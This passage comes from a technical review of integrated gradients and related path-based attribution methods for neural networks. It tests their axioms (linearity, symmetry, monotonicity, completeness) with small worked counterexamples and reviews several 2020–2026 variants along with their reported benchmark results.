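The other problem concerns the class of functions. The paper assumes that the Taylor series of an analytic function converges on the whole box, which is not always true. For $1/(1+x^2)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, the successive approximations at the input diverge (1, −3, 13, −51, ...). Integrated gradients attributes the true change of −0.8 to the single feature, so it fails the continuity axiom itself. Softplus, the smooth replacement for ReLU, has the same problem. Its series around zero converges only for inputs smaller than $\pi/\alpha$ in absolute value, and a close approximation to ReLU requires a large $\alpha$. The theorem is sound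 for functions whose Taylor series and its derivatives converge throughout the box. Allowing any polynomials whose gradients approach that of $F$, not only Taylor polynomials, would extend the theorem to all smooth functions.

The monomial rule is a weaker reason to choose integrated gradients than the other axioms are, because it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The shares it gives also depend on how the developer encodes the data. If a model receives $u = x_1^2$ instead of $x_1$, the function $x_1^2x_2$ becomes $ux_2$, and the rule now gives the two inputs equal shares.

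Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists, and they point out that no cost-sharing method has all the properties economists want. In their view, the axioms that distinguish integrated gradients indicate the contexts in which it is preferable, and other contexts may have axioms that exclude it. They also list theorems from economics that characterize the Aumann–Shapley method in other ways, for example by what happens when agents merge or split. Those theorems could supply further axioms for models, although features such as pixels do not merge or split as customers' accounts do.

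### Methods that change the path

Many recent methods integrate along paths other than the straight line, usually to get cleaner images. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, for a given path, the path integral is the only attribution method that satisfies its axioms. One of these axioms requires that a feature's attribution depend only on that feature's own small contributions along the path. The theorem leaves open which path to use.

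The single-path theorem shows that a method whose path depends only on the baseline and the input satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy. Unless that path is straight, the method must violate at least one of monotonicity, symmetry and affine scale invariance. If the path also depends on the model, linearity is not guaranteed, and none of the four characterizations applies.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* takes the second approach, because gradients along the straight line can be large for pixels that have little to do with the prediction, and these gradients do not always cancel. At each step, the method moves only the pixels with the smallest absolute partial derivatives among those that have not reached their final values. In practice, these are about 10% of the total. Pixels with large derivatives move last.

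A small function shows how this breaks linearity. For $F = x_1x_2 + 2x_1 + x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the derivative for $x_2$ is smaller, so $x_2$ moves first and receives 1, and $x_1$ then receives 3. For $G = x_2 - x_1$, every path method gives −1 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, so linearity requires attributions of 2 and 2 for $F+G$. But in $F+G = x_1x_2 + x_1 + 2x_2$ the derivative for $x_1$ is smaller, so $x_1$ moves first and the attributions are 1 and 3. The method attributes the interaction $x_1x_2$ entirely to whichever feature moves last, and adding the linear term $G$ changes which feature that is.

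The attributions also depend on the units of the inputs. If $x_1$ is measured in units a quarter as large, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ falls to a quarter of its previous value, so $x_1$ moves first and the attributions of $F$ become 2 and 2. This violates affine scale invariance, but it matters little for images, where all pixels share a unit.

The paper's symmetry claim is true under the exact definition, but it depends on ties. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, both derivatives stay equal and each feature receives one half. At $(1, 1.001)$, the tie breaks immediately, so $x_2$ moves first and $x_1$ receives nearly everything. At $(1.001, 1)$, the result is reversed.

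In return, the paper reports better agreement between attributions and the regions in which human annotators had marked the object. The score is the area under a curve, with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Method | Photographs, Inception network | Retinal images |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, no use of the model | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.662 | 0.830 |
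| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided, with 20 anchor points | 0.696 | 0.863 |

The path must pass through the anchor points, which lie on the straight line. Without them, the guided method did worse than an edge detector on the retinal images, which suggests that an unconstrained path that depends on the model can produce very poor attributions. The measure also gives higher scores to attributions that fall on the object, even if the network bases its prediction on the background.

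A second test in the paper adds up each pixel's attributions around a closed loop, from an image through two random images and back, and treats any nonzero total as an error. On one network, the guided method had a mean squared error of about $0.7\times10^{-7}$, against $3.8\times10^{-7}$ for integrated gradients. The test is weak evidence of accuracy, because a method that attributed zero to every pixel would score perfectly.

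Blur Integrated Gradients (2020) follows a path that sharpens a heavily blurred image. The path does not depend on the model, so the method keeps linearity. But the path is not monotone, as in the earlier case of a dark pixel between two bright ones. Let $c$ be the dark pixel and $b$ one of its neighbors, and let the score be $b(1+c)$. Since $b$ is larger while $c$ falls back to zero than it was while $c$ rose, $c$ receives a negative attribution. This violates non-decreasing positivity, because on any monotone path between the endpoints $c$ stays at zero, and the score equals $b$ and never falls. The method's advantage is that every image on the path is a blurred version of the original, which has fewer artifacts than a partly darkened or masked one. As the table shows, it improved slightly on integrated gradients in the annotation test for photographs, but not for retinal images.

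Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) follow a similar idea in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. They use a singular value decomposition to write the difference between image and baseline as a sum of simple patterns, then introduce the patterns from largest to smallest, so that large structures appear before fine detail. They state that changing only the path preserves the "full axiomatic guarantees" of integrated gradients. They also prove a symmetry property for rotations and reflections of the whole image that leave the model's output unchanged, but it does not cover two interchangeable pixels.

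A four-pixel image can show the difference. The baseline is black, and every pixel ends at 1 except the lower right one, which ends at 0.

| Pixel | Baseline | After the largest pattern alone | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Upper right | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

If the score is the product of the two upper pixels, the method with the paper's recommended setting attributes 0.28 to the left one and 0.72 to the right one, even though they are interchangeable and have equal values at both ends of the path. The path is also not monotone, since the upper left pixel overshoots and the lower right one brightens and then darkens. If the score is the upper right pixel times the sum of one and the lower right pixel, the lower right pixel receives −0.22, although its value is the same at both ends and the score is nondecreasing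 inside the box. The method still satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance.

Kim and colleagues report cleaner attribution maps and better scores than earlier path methods on several image datasets, with almost no extra computation. They caution that their mathematical argument for the path does not show that the resulting attributions are more faithful to the model.

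Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, let the model shape the path again. They measure the length of a path by the total rise and fall of the output along it, and choose the shortest path, which tends to avoid regions with steep gradients. This again gives up the guarantee of linearity, and they propose a new axiom instead, no-cancellation completeness:

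$$\sum_i |A_i| = |F(x)-F(x')| .$$

They state a theorem that a path method satisfies this axiom if and only if its path is a shortest one. A linear function is a counterexample. For $F = x_1 - x_2/2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, every path gives attributions of 1 to $x_1$ and −1/2 to $x_2$. Their absolute values add up to 1.5, but the output changes by only 0.5, so the axiom fails even for the straight line, which is a shortest path because the output rises steadily along it. The output never both rises and falls along a shortest path, but one feature can still raise it while another lowers it. The axiom is also undesirable here, since $x_2$ does lower the score.

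Their experiments are separate from the theorem. For images, they replaced the shortest path with an approximation that balances closeness to the straight line against the size of the gradient. On 100 photographs, they hid the pixels with the largest attributions and measured how far the predicted probability fell. The average fall, summarized over many amounts of hidden area, was 0.27 for their method, 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.16 for a random order. The paper gives no confidence intervals. Their method took about 14 minutes per image, compared with one second for integrated gradients.

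Salek and Enguehard contrast their method with Manifold Integrated Gradients (2024), which takes its path from a generative model of the data, so the intermediate images look realistic. The path is the same for every classifier trained on those data, which preserves linearity. But a curved path of this kind need not be monotone or treat interchangeable pixels alike.

Two other variants leave the straight line in place and alter what happens along it. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the line between the original baseline and the input. A baseline at the fraction $s$ of the way collects only the gradients after $s$, so if all fractions are equally likely, the average is

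$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 t\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt .$$

The method gives more weight to gradients near the input. For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ the attributions are 1/2 and 1/4, which keep the ratio of 2 to 1 but add up to 3/4 instead of 1, so the method does not satisfy completeness for the original baseline. This is consistent with Samet and Tauman's result that, without completeness, their other axioms allow any weighting along the diagonal. The paper presents the averaging as a remedy for noisy gradients and for dependence on one baseline, with little extra computation.

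*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes methods that divide each small change in the output among the inputs, using weights computed from the gradient. Completeness holds if the weights add up to 1. The existing method Important Direction Gradient Integration makes them proportional to the squares of the partial derivatives. For the linear function $2x_1+x_2$, going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, it gives 2.4 and 0.6 instead of 2 and 1, the contributions of the two terms. If only $x_2$ changes, $x_1$ still receives 80% of the attribution.

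*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces the model's output at each point on the path with its average over a distribution of inputs. The path leads from a distribution with little information about the features to one with much more. Attributions add up to the change in this average, so completeness holds for a different quantity. The uniqueness theorems do not apply directly, because they assume a function and two inputs.

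### Features inside a network

Researchers also use integrated gradients to measure how strongly each feature of one hidden layer affects each feature of the next. With $d$ features in each layer, measuring this by removing one connection at a time takes about $d^2$ runs of the network. Integrated gradients takes a number of backward passes proportional to $d$, because each pass covers all the features of the earlier layer.

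A separate argument supports the straight line in this setting. Pixels and incomes are given in advance, but the activations of a hidden layer form a vector that can be described along many different sets of axes. Affine scale invariance covers stretching each axis, but not mixing it with the others. Suppose a method must also use the same paths when the axes rotate, and those paths must be monotone along every set of axes. If the first axis points from the baseline to the actual activation vector, all other coordinates are zero at both ends, and a monotone path must keep them at zero, so it can only be the straight line. This also excludes averages of several paths, so the argument needs neither symmetry nor the restriction to a single path.

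For example, let two activations rise from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and define the new coordinates $u = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (x_2-x_1)/\sqrt2$. The straight path lies along $u$, so $v$ stays zero. If the next layer computes $uv^2$, its output is also zero along this path, and integrated gradients attributes nothing to either direction. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ change one at a time instead, $v$ becomes nonzero on the way. Along these edge paths, $u$ receives about 0.24 and $v$ about −0.24, although $v$ is zero at both endpoints.

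The argument relies on keeping the same paths when the axes change. A user could instead recompute the Shapley values with $u$ and $v$ as the features. Only $u$ changes, so it would receive the whole change in the output under that method as well. Rotation therefore excludes the baseline Shapley method only if attributions for different axes must come from the same paths. That requirement is reasonable if the intermediate activations matter, since edge paths can pass through combinations of activations that the network never produces.

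For a single input, the aligned axes also make the result trivial, because all credit goes to the direction of the activation vector, which differs for every input. Finding directions that the network reuses requires attributions for many inputs. Averaging these attributions allows positive and negative values to cancel. Taking their root mean square prevents this, but the results no longer satisfy completeness.

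The choice of baseline remains unsettled too. Zero is simple, but a sigmoid maps 0 to 1/2, so a zero baseline in one layer does not produce a zero baseline in the next. The average activation has a similar problem. If an activation is equally often −1 and 1, its average is 0, which a ReLU maps to 0, but the average after the ReLU is 1/2. When the baselines of two layers do not match in this way, the attributions to one layer have a different total from the attributions to the next.

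Some researchers doubt completeness in this setting because it makes the slope near an artificial baseline count as much as the slope near the actual activation. Without completeness, points near the actual activation could get more weight, as in the path-sampled variant, but the attributions would no longer have a fixed total. The rotation argument can justify a straight line, but it doesn't determine where the line begins or how much each point on it should count.
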